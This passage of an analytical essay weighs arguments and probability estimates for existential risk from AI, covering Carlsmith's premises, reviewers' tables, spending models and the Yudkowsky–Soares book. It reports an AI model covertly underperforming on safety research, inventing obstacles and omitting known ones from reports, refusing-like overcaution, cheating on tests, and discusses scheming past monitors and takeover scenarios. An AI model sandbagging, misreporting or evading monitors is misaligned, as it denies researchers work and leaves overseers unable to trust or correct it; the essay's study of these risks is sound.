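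Thorstad's objection does carry over in one respect, because among the claims he considers implausible and poorly supported is that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can tractably reduce. It is a fair challenge, and a decade's danger to 8 billion people can't absorb as many discounts as a future of 10 to the power of 50. It also needs fewer of them. Suppose that superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving this decade, that it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, and that a large research program could remove 1 percent of the danger. The program would then save

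8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 80,000

lives in expectation. All three numbers are invented and each would need its own defense, but none of them depends on what happens in a million years.

One attempt to provide the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for is Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023), which uses classes of events comparable to the arrival of artificial general intelligence to estimate the risk before considering the details of AI. The classes gave estimates of between 5 and 60 percent for the chance that AI will control the resources humans now control, with averages of roughly 16 to 26 percent. Freitas Groff thinks the chance of extinction is much lower and that the existential risk, which includes disempowerment, falls somewhere in between. Most of the classes did not support better-than-even odds of doom. He acknowledges that the exercise was rough and took many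 judgment calls, but as far as it goes, it favors the weak conclusion over the strong one.

Other comparisons give very different answers. Vasco Grilo started from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. His own guess for humanity over the next ten years is even lower, at 1 in 10 million. He was commenting on *ai might kill everyone*, which puts p(doom) at a few percent and calls for much more work on the problem. He repeated his guess under Chappell's January post, and said he knew of no quantitative empirical model that suggested otherwise.

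Grilo's number is small enough to threaten the weak conclusion. It is at Price's aviation standard, and below the levels at which, according to Thorstad, the mathematicians Condorcet and Borel proposed to disregard a probability (about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, respectively). A recent proposal by the philosopher Bradley Monton sets the level far lower, at 1 in 2 quadrillion. Even so, Grilo agrees that there should be some investigation and some precautions, and denies only that more are urgent.

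But Grilo's guess is so low that a small chance of error in his method could undermine it. The history of mammals may be a poor guide, because no other mammal has tried to build something more intelligent than itself. If there is a 1 percent chance that it is a poor guide, and a 1 percent risk of extinction in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his guess. To keep his figure, Grilo needs to be extremely confident in his method, or confident that any other method would also give a tiny risk.

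### Can work reduce the risk?

Fergusq's other objection was that a risk can be real without being worth working on. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, usually judge a cause by its importance, its tractability (how much good extra work would do) and its neglectedness (how little others are already doing). In fergusq's opinion, AI risk fails all three tests. Fergusq thinks it isn't neglected, because the field already has plenty of money, and isn't tractable, because researchers can't yet study superintelligence and instead pursue sidetracks that make no measurable difference, while regulators don't know what to regulate and could only ban AI research outright.

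Chappell said that he didn't know enough about safety research to reply. This leaves a gap in his argument, because his fourth premise is that we shouldn't neglect credible risks, and it doesn't address whether anything would help.

The claim that nobody can study the problem yet is weaker than it used to be, because researchers can now study agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If LeCun is right that such incidents were preventable, then ordinary engineering can reduce at least some of the danger. It is less clear whether work on today's systems will help with superintelligence. Researchers might learn from it how unwanted goals arise, or superintelligence might be so different that most of the lessons don't apply.

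The weak conclusion claims only that society as a whole should spend something on the risk, so AI safety doesn't have to be neglected enough to be the best use of an effective altruist's next dollar. Mathers doesn't know whether it is the best use, and he gives his own money to animal welfare, but he still thinks society should spend something. A field can be too crowded to be anyone's best option and still be well worth funding, as with cancer research. Heavy spending also doesn't prove that enough is being done, since Anthropic, by Hubinger's account, still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

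The economist Charles Jones has modeled how much tractability matters. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines selfish people who place no value on future generations and choose how much of their income to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. If s is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which it falls when people spend 1 percent more on reducing it. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes V about 180. With a 1 percent risk and an η of only 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so these people should spend nearly 2 percent of their income.

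Nobody knows the real values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of assumptions about how effective spending is. In 65 percent of them, the best choice was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP every year. In 33 percent it was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very low or the spending was ineffective. If spending is five times less effective than in his central assumptions, the best amount drops to zero, even though the risk of extinction is still 1 percent.

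The zeros probably understate the value of small budgets. In the model's central case, spending a whole year's GDP removes only half of the risk that money can remove, and the first million dollars does hardly more good than the thousandth million. In practice, the first few hundred researchers in a new field often find inexpensive ways to help. But Jones had to assume his figures for effectiveness, as Chappell had to assume his 1 percent, and we can't tell from the model which third of the simulations we live in. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reaches a similar result: even the fairly low forecasts from a 2022 tournament justify high spending, provided that cost-effective ways to reduce the risk exist.

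Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) relates the argument for such work, which is that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over 8 million.

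The arithmetic is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so that reduction would save a little over 8 million lives in expectation. If he means a *relative* cut of 0.1 percent, a 10 percent risk would fall to 9.99 percent, saving about 800,000 lives in expectation, which would still be an excellent return on funding a small institute.

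Gowers's claim is conditional, however, and the size of the risk limits what mathematicians could achieve. If the risk is 10 percent, they would have to remove a hundredth of it, which is ambitious for one institute but not absurd, whereas if it is 0.1 percent, they would have to remove all of it. On Grilo's estimate of the risk, even a perfect solution would save only about 800 lives over the decade in expectation. The calculation also assumes that the work does no harm. Safety research might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, or give them false confidence, and any increase in the risk would count against the 8 million at the same rate.

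According to Gowers, Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more than mathematics, especially in the short term, but he wants everyone who can help to do so. Gowers is no expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He joined the institute's scientific advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

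## What has to be true for the strong conclusion to hold?

Defenders of the strong conclusion also have to explain why the various ways of avoiding catastrophe are unlikely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares make the fullest attempt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer, and choose the book as the closest thing to one.

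The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a qualification. The full thesis, as quoted in Lawfare, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident about that case than the strong conclusion requires. They compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt. A critical reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, takes this to mean a probability above 98 percent. That leaves very little room for a mistake in the argument, and under Ord and colleagues' formula for model uncertainty, the chance of such a mistake would count against the prediction. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are badly overconfident and settles on 60 percent could still accept the strong conclusion.

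### The three steps

The writer Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she finds three explicit premises in the book:

1. A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.
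3. All existing plans to prevent this will fail.

Piper thinks the book is strongest on the claim that a superintelligence could destroy us. Yudkowsky and Soares point out how easily a modern army would defeat one from the 1800s. They also tell a story in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people need the AI to find cures. They don't predict this specific scenario, only that something much smarter than us would find a way. Piper prefers an example from her own home, where young children are astounded when a parent works out who spilled the superglue. Human plans for trapping a superintelligence remind her of five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. She also doubts that people would follow a good containment plan if they had one, since they already run code from AI on their own computers without supervision.

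A parent does have advantages besides intelligence, such as money and car keys, and an AI would have to acquire the equivalents. But companies are already giving AI agents accounts to run and businesses to manage, and some agents have persuaded people to send them a lot of money.

The argument about goals starts from the fact that developers train AI instead of writing its goals by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can correct a trained model's goals by adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. A much more capable AI would also have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that keep telling it how helpful it is. Most goals also give an AI no particular reason to keep the atmosphere breathable or to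 spare people who might build a rival AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, after which people invented condoms. *Everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that most people still want children, and want their own instead of a genetically superior stranger's. The analogy gives little support to either side, because evolution involved no tests of how its methods would work in new conditions, whereas developers can run such tests, though only in conditions they can create.

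Piper was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough to survive. Chatbots have sometimes discouraged suicidal people from seeking help, despite their makers' efforts, but they also answer every time that two and two is four. She doesn't know which behavior better predicts whether a superintelligence would reliably want us alive.

On existing plans, Scher and colleagues argue that developers are failing at much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie about it. This is good evidence that today's methods aren't good enough for superintelligence, but weaker evidence that nobody will find better ones in time. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, where Soares is president, and quote the book's thesis, but they defend only the claim that success is "far from guaranteed".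 They think a 10 percent chance of extinction would already justify the international agreement they propose.

### The premise Shlegeris finds missing

Shlegeris, who puts the probability of AI takeover at 35 percent, would recommend the book to newcomers and is sympathetic to something like its qualified thesis. His main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares often state or imply the unqualified version, that everyone dies if anyone *ever* builds superintelligence. They need a further premise to get from the qualified thesis to the unqualified one, and Shlegeris sees two candidates.

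One premise is that superintelligence will arrive in a world very similar to today's. That could happen if it comes very soon, or if weaker AI has little effect on the world first. Shlegeris used to argue this way, until he began to change his mind about how suddenly AI would improve. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this premise, because they take no position on when superintelligence will come and don't argue that weaker AI will be unimportant.

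The other candidate is that the world may look very different by then, but the differences won't help. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, but he doesn't. He pictures superintelligence arriving after people have already lived with AI much more powerful than today's. Researchers would have had far more practice in getting AI to do things, and would often have seen it act in unintended ways with noticeably bad results. He thinks this period will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about it in the book.

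His objection does more damage to near certainty than to the strong conclusion. Suppose that catastrophe has a 95 percent chance if superintelligence arrives in a world like today's, and a 25 percent chance if it arrives in a better prepared one. (Both numbers are invented, and they assume that somebody does build it.) The total then passes one half once the chance of a world like today's reaches about 36 percent:

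0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.502.

So a person who thinks superintelligence may well be only two or three years away can accept the strong conclusion without believing that preparation is useless. To reach 90 percent overall with the same numbers, that person would need to be 93 percent sure that superintelligence will arrive in a world like today's.

Even a short period of preparation can greatly change people's estimates of the risk. One reader of *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's case, wrote that three years of working with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent would make takeover seem about a third as likely, which would lower an estimate of 90 percent to 30 percent.

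Shlegeris also lists weaker claims he would support. One is that it is pretty unclear whether we will survive. Another is that there are various reasons to think people might prevent an AI takeover, but none is airtight, and many require every company with dangerous models to carry out safety measures competently. A third is that we should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from developers, who are not on track to justify that kind of confidence. These claims are consistent with a probability of 35 percent, but they would also be consistent with 60 percent.

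Part of his 35 percent comes from risks outside the book's thesis. He also sees substantial risk from AI that is not wildly superintelligent, to which people might cede control, either on purpose or because they can't avoid it. So refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not bring his estimate down to zero.

### Piper's two implicit premises

Piper finds two more premises that the book depends on but barely defends. One is that nobody can build superintelligence in the near term without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. In her experience, intelligent skeptics imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly but has no goals of its own, not a hostile superintelligence that we build and then outwit. Piper guesses that current projects will produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but far from it in general. She can therefore accept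 the book's title while doubting that anyone will manage to build what it describes.

One reply is that companies want to sell AI that does more than answer questions. Piper herself notes that they hope to offer "AI employees" that act independently, and Scher and colleagues observe that models are getting better at pursuing goals as they learn to complete longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence that lets long-running models solve difficult problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. So somebody will probably build AI that pursues a goal for weeks at a time, but it is less clear whether that AI would still have any goals after finishing the task.

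The other implicit premise Piper identifies is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Waiting would be too dangerous if a company might accidentally create superintelligence overnight, but she found the case for a sudden jump the weakest part of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument against waiting that would still apply if progress were gradual.

### A test nobody can repeat

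They argue that the first attempt at aligning a superintelligence has to work, because failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism, that failing on the "first really dangerous try" is fatal. The book's online resources develop the idea in a passage that a reader copied into the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

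The passage divides the future into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so people can survive their mistakes and learn from them. After, it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to do all their testing Before, but the results have to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether your co-worker Bob would make a good dictator of your country by making him mock dictator of your town. You would learn little from this, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, and because he doesn't face the very different temptation of ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

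Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over. But they would need a theory of when an AI's state of mind in such a test matches the one it would have if the chance were real, and nobody can test that theory safely either. The AI's mind would also change as it grew more capable, or it might build successors with quite different minds.

This argument is a good answer to people who think gradual progress removes the problem. However small the steps are, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and before that point even a hostile system has a reason to behave well. The argument also answers the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore experiments. They accept that we can learn about weak AI by experimenting on it, but ask why those lessons should apply to AI that could defeat us.

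We can't repeat the test of whether alignment methods carry over to an AI that is able to take over, but we may still be likely to pass it. One commenter remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers occasionally get something right on the first try, as with some space probes, but say that this takes robust tools and strong theories, which AI research lacks. Their strong conclusion therefore also requires the premise that becoming able to take over is the sort of change that usually breaks alignment methods. One defender of their view thought this was obvious, because only then does an AI have a real incentive to turn on us, but admitted to having little more to offer and called the disagreement "a brute difference in intuition".

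### Will people see it coming?

An alignment researcher in the same discussion gave the best answer to the story about Bob. In reality there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and after that a Bob might become mayor and then governor of a province. For the catastrophe to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. They would also have to care enough about their successors to leave the takeover to them. The researcher thinks this is possible but very unlikely, and expects increasingly large failures long before one could kill everybody.

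The replies focused more on what fixing failures would achieve than on whether failures would appear. Suppose a company catches a model scheming and trains it until the scheming stops. The model may have changed, or it may now decide, in a brief thought that the monitors miss, not to consider a takeover until it could win. The company can't find out which in advance, because the improved monitoring isn't really tested until an AI can take over. The replies are right that a clean record proves little, but that isn't a reason to expect the worst. The researcher also granted that people might explain the failures away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

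Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like that. Their online supplement *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* tells the story of OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fiber submersible. The company answered doubts about the hull by saying that sensors would warn of trouble. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognized an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded on a dive, killing everyone aboard. The story is meant to show that measurements don't help people who lack a theory of what they mean. But OceanGate is an odd example of an immature science, because experts outside the company had understood the danger and warned it in writing. The story is better evidence that reckless companies ignore warnings than that nobody could have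 understood them.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the same supplement, says there may be. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth as much damage, so the early signs may be undramatic and easy to dismiss. People might even draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could say that they now had to build better AI for defense. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that after COVID, scientists largely continued experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

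These are sensible reasons not to rely on a warning, and they answer Piper's point about waiting fairly well. But the strong conclusion also requires that people will *probably* waste the warnings, and a few examples of people acting foolishly can't show that. Regulators have tightened rules after disasters, as the supplement itself notes when it describes how thoroughly the US investigates every plane crash.

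### Can AI do the safety research?

Many optimists, including Scott Alexander, hope that AI itself will do much of the safety research. *Everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how this might go. Developers would only need an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert a year, not one they could trust with absolute power, a standard most people would fail. (Its author had a kind and apparently ethical college friend who said he would, if he could, kill everyone and replace them with computing matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible.) Developers would ask the first AI to build one they could trust with two-year tasks, ask that one to build a better one still, and so on, so that no system ever had to align another that was vastly smarter than itself.

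The obvious difficulty is how the weaker AI could supervise the stronger one. Many copies of the weaker AI could work together to grade a single answer. Or it could set forecasting problems from historical data, using outcomes that the stronger AI has no access to. Labor would be plentiful, since 10,000 copies of a good researcher running at ten times human speed would do 100,000 years of work in a year. But each copy would do only ten years of work in that time, which would be a serious limit if each discovery depended on the one before.

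Yudkowsky and Soares answer on page 190 of the book that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the problem, and that one smarter than humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to trust until someone had solved it. They also believe the problem is very hard. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* quotes their view that in seventy years scientists have made only a little progress on understanding intelligence well enough to craft it. Their reply works well against a plan that depends on one brilliant AI, but less well against a plan that uses thousands of ordinary ones whose work people can check.

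Critics in the comments doubted that people could check an AI's alignment work. One wrote that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A program can check whether Claude tampered with the tests in those tasks, but nobody has such a simple way to tell whether a proposed change will make the next AI more trustworthy or only better at escaping supervision. Another recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the human judges couldn't see the difference. An AI could similarly learn to write alignment plans that are convincing but useless.

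The post concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a probability of takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. One commenter objected that a question can look open only because nobody has spelled out the answer. Someone asked for the last digit of 139 factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139, might think every digit is equally likely. But one of those numbers is 10, so the last digit has to be 0. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found reasoning that is almost as hard to reject once you've seen it. However, everyone who hears the factorial explanation accepts it at once, while plenty of capable people have studied Yudkowsky's argument for years without accepting it.

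### How people read the evidence of 2026

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published the report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on AI safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company first noticed this in August, after researchers complained that Astra dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

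OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, describing one as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety versions and 16 percent in the capability versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no difference.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Safety research often involves things that look harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor. When OpenAI left out every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tasks that raised doubts may have differed in other ways. OpenAI also can't rule out motives that Astra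 didn't write down.

People who think the time before superintelligence will help can find support here. Researchers caught the problem in a system that could not have taken over, measured it, and found that it had grown during one stage of training. Similarly, earlier in the year, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure while its staff were trying out a long-running model. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own progress.

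The July episode did not reassure Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog. He thinks gradual development can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that they are sitting on a time bomb if they patch one symptom after another. GPT-6 Astra added to his worry. His post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Soares, who wrote that such a surprise shows developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and that it is time to back off. OpenAI's monitors had mostly failed to flag the underperformance as misalignment, and the company never found its exact cause. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

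These readings don't follow people's estimates of the risk very closely. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported estimate is 70 percent, thinks Astra probably found the tasks sketchy and didn't want to refuse openly. But he adds that such behavior can slow down safety research relative to other research, whatever the motive. For the plan of having AI do the safety work, this slowdown matters more than the motive. The ratio in OpenAI's test surely doesn't hold everywhere, but if it did, Astra would be five eighths as useful for safety as for making AI more capable. That would make it harder for safety research to keep up, but wouldn't make the plan hopeless.

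The finding has little bearing on the argument about the first try. Astra had no real opportunity to take over the world, so the finding doesn't show what it would do if it had one.

### From 20 percent to 95

Someone at 20 percent and someone at 95 may agree that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and that today's training gives no assurance about what it would want. They may even agree on the numbers for a world like today's. Suppose that both expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and that both put the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent if it arrives in such a world. One of them thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of that, and puts the risk at 12 percent if the world has had time to prepare. (All of these numbers are invented.) That person's total is

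0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.203,

or about 20 percent. The other thinks the risk stays at 95 percent however much the world changes first.

The person at 95 percent and the person at 20 percent accept the same qualified thesis but disagree about the premise Shlegeris rejects, that the changes before superintelligence won't help. The person at 95 percent has to be confident that safety methods will stop working once AI can take over, that AI won't find better ones while people can still trust it, and that companies and governments won't stop in time. The person at 20 percent can doubt that safety methods will keep working, that AI will find better ones, or that companies and governments will stop, as long as there is a high chance that at least one of these will happen.

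Someone could also share all the fears of the person at 95 percent but put the risk near 20 percent because they doubt, as Piper does, that anyone will build such a system. If a company announced that it was about to succeed, this person's estimate would jump to about 95 percent. The person who was counting on preparation would want to know how the safety research was going before changing their estimate.

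## How can the same chain of steps give one person 1 percent and another 90?

A single disputed premise can separate someone at 20 percent from someone at 95. A string of milder disagreements can do the same, because a catastrophe that requires several steps is only as probable as all of them together. To find that probability, we multiply the chances of the steps, each given the ones before it. With three steps the rule is

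P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and longer chains work the same way. The rule is a theorem, so people who apply it to AI argue about which steps to include and what numbers to give them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They need not be superintelligent.

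Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
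| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40 percent estimates lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power in any circumstances. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, since developers can limit what a system is able to do and test it before release. The other 40 percent estimate is for disempowerment. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and damage on that scale is far from losing control of the world. He thought humanity might still manage to correct the problem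 after such a disaster, though the situation would look dire.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent but did not publish new numbers for the premises. Even certainty about the first premise would have raised the product to only 8 percent, so he had probably become more confident in some of the others too. Small increases would have been enough, since adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product from 5 percent to 12.

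Carlsmith's best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

### How the differences multiply

It is easiest to see why the range is so wide if every step has the same probability.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
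| --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.07% |
| 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 89% | 50% |
| 98.5% | 91% |

Someone who gives each of six steps a 46 percent chance ends up at 1 percent, while someone who gives each step 98.5 percent ends up at 91 percent. The second person's number is only a little more than twice the first person's at any single step, but almost a hundred times as high after all six.

The weak conclusion needs only a non-negligible probability, so six doubtful steps can be enough to support it. If the six steps are the only route to catastrophe, the strong conclusion needs an average of about 89 percent per step. No step can be below 50 percent either, because a product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest of them. Carlsmith gave two steps 40 percent, and either one would have kept his total below one half even if he had been certain of the other five steps.

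### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and people who work on AI to review the report and give their own probabilities for its premises. Carlsmith (2021) published the answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and later added more. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the premises, and Carlsmith reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows each reviewer's probabilities, their product, and the total the reviewer stated, which could differ from the product.

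| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
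| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
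| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Two reviewers don't fit the table because they didn't give a separate probability for every premise. Nate Soares merged several premises and gave 85, 95 and 95 percent for what remained, which multiply to about 77 percent. He put his total somewhat higher. An anonymous computer scientist left one premise blank and put the total below 0.001 percent.

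The product of Kokotajlo's estimates is 108 times the product of Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5, disempowerment for 3.2, timelines for 2.6, and the other three premises together for about 2.6. The incentives premise explains little of the disagreement, because everyone in the table except Thorstad gave it between 50 and 90 percent.

The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith in a different place. They were twice as confident as he was that the first three premises would all hold. But they gave the last three, assuming the first three, a combined probability of 0.5 percent, where he gave 25. Most of that difference comes from the premise about disempowerment, which they put at 5 percent and he put at 40. They expected people to build the AI systems the argument describes and have trouble aligning them, but also to stop them in time. They also put the chance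 that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 40 percent, where he put it at 95. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Using his figure for that premise would raise their overall estimate from 0.2 percent to 0.5.

Thorstad's total of about 1 in 5 million is so low mainly because of two answers, 0.1 percent for alignment difficulty and 0.5 percent for disempowerment. Replacing them with Carlsmith's 40 percent for each raises the total to 0.7 percent, about 32,000 times as high. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one reader laughed at Thorstad's total and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, but called some of the reviewers' numbers "pretty ridiculous".

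The timeline numbers look the most dated in the table, because most of the reviewers answered in 2021 or 2022 and AI has advanced a lot since. If we set everyone's timeline estimate to 90 percent and change nothing else, Wallace's total rises from 2 percent to 15, so it was low mostly because he expected such AI to come late. Garfinkel's reaches only 1.2 percent, because he mainly doubted that it would be hard to train AI not to seek power, and faster progress doesn't resolve that doubt.

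### Objections to multiplying

Soares agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5 percent, but thought that number much too low. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give too low a number because it counts only one route to catastrophe. A company might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith recognized that his product was a lower bound for this reason, and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that didn't fit his premises. He left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves. Lifland gave 30 percent for Carlsmith's scenario but 35 to 40 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

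Another objection is that people are reluctant to give extreme numbers. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any step can't get a six-step total above 53 percent, however convinced they are. A minimum of 10 percent per step is much less restrictive, since the total can still be as low as one in a million. So ordinary caution about extreme answers lowers the total for a long chain far more than it raises it. One commenter on the reviews pointed out that anyone can exploit this by adding irrelevant steps. Ten extra conditions that are practically certain, each given only 99 percent for the sake of modesty, would lower the total by about a tenth.

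Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it seems to have affected some of the reviewers. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers came to only 0.4 percent, because he would have predicted a couple of percent, and he thought the number of steps might have biased the result. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, and he cited the fallacy as a reason for his higher overall estimate of 65 percent. The difference matters because the threshold for the strong conclusion, one half, lies between the two figures. Kokotajlo accepts that conclusion, but a reader who trusts his six answers more than his overall judgment should count him as rejecting it.

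Carlsmith tested for the problem by compressing his argument into three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent. This is a weak test, since he already knew what total he was aiming for and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six steps. He gave a better reply in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he said that refusing to split a claim can hide how many conditions it depends on. For example, someone who assigns 60 percent to "AI takes over" may not have noticed how much has to happen first, because it sounds like one event.

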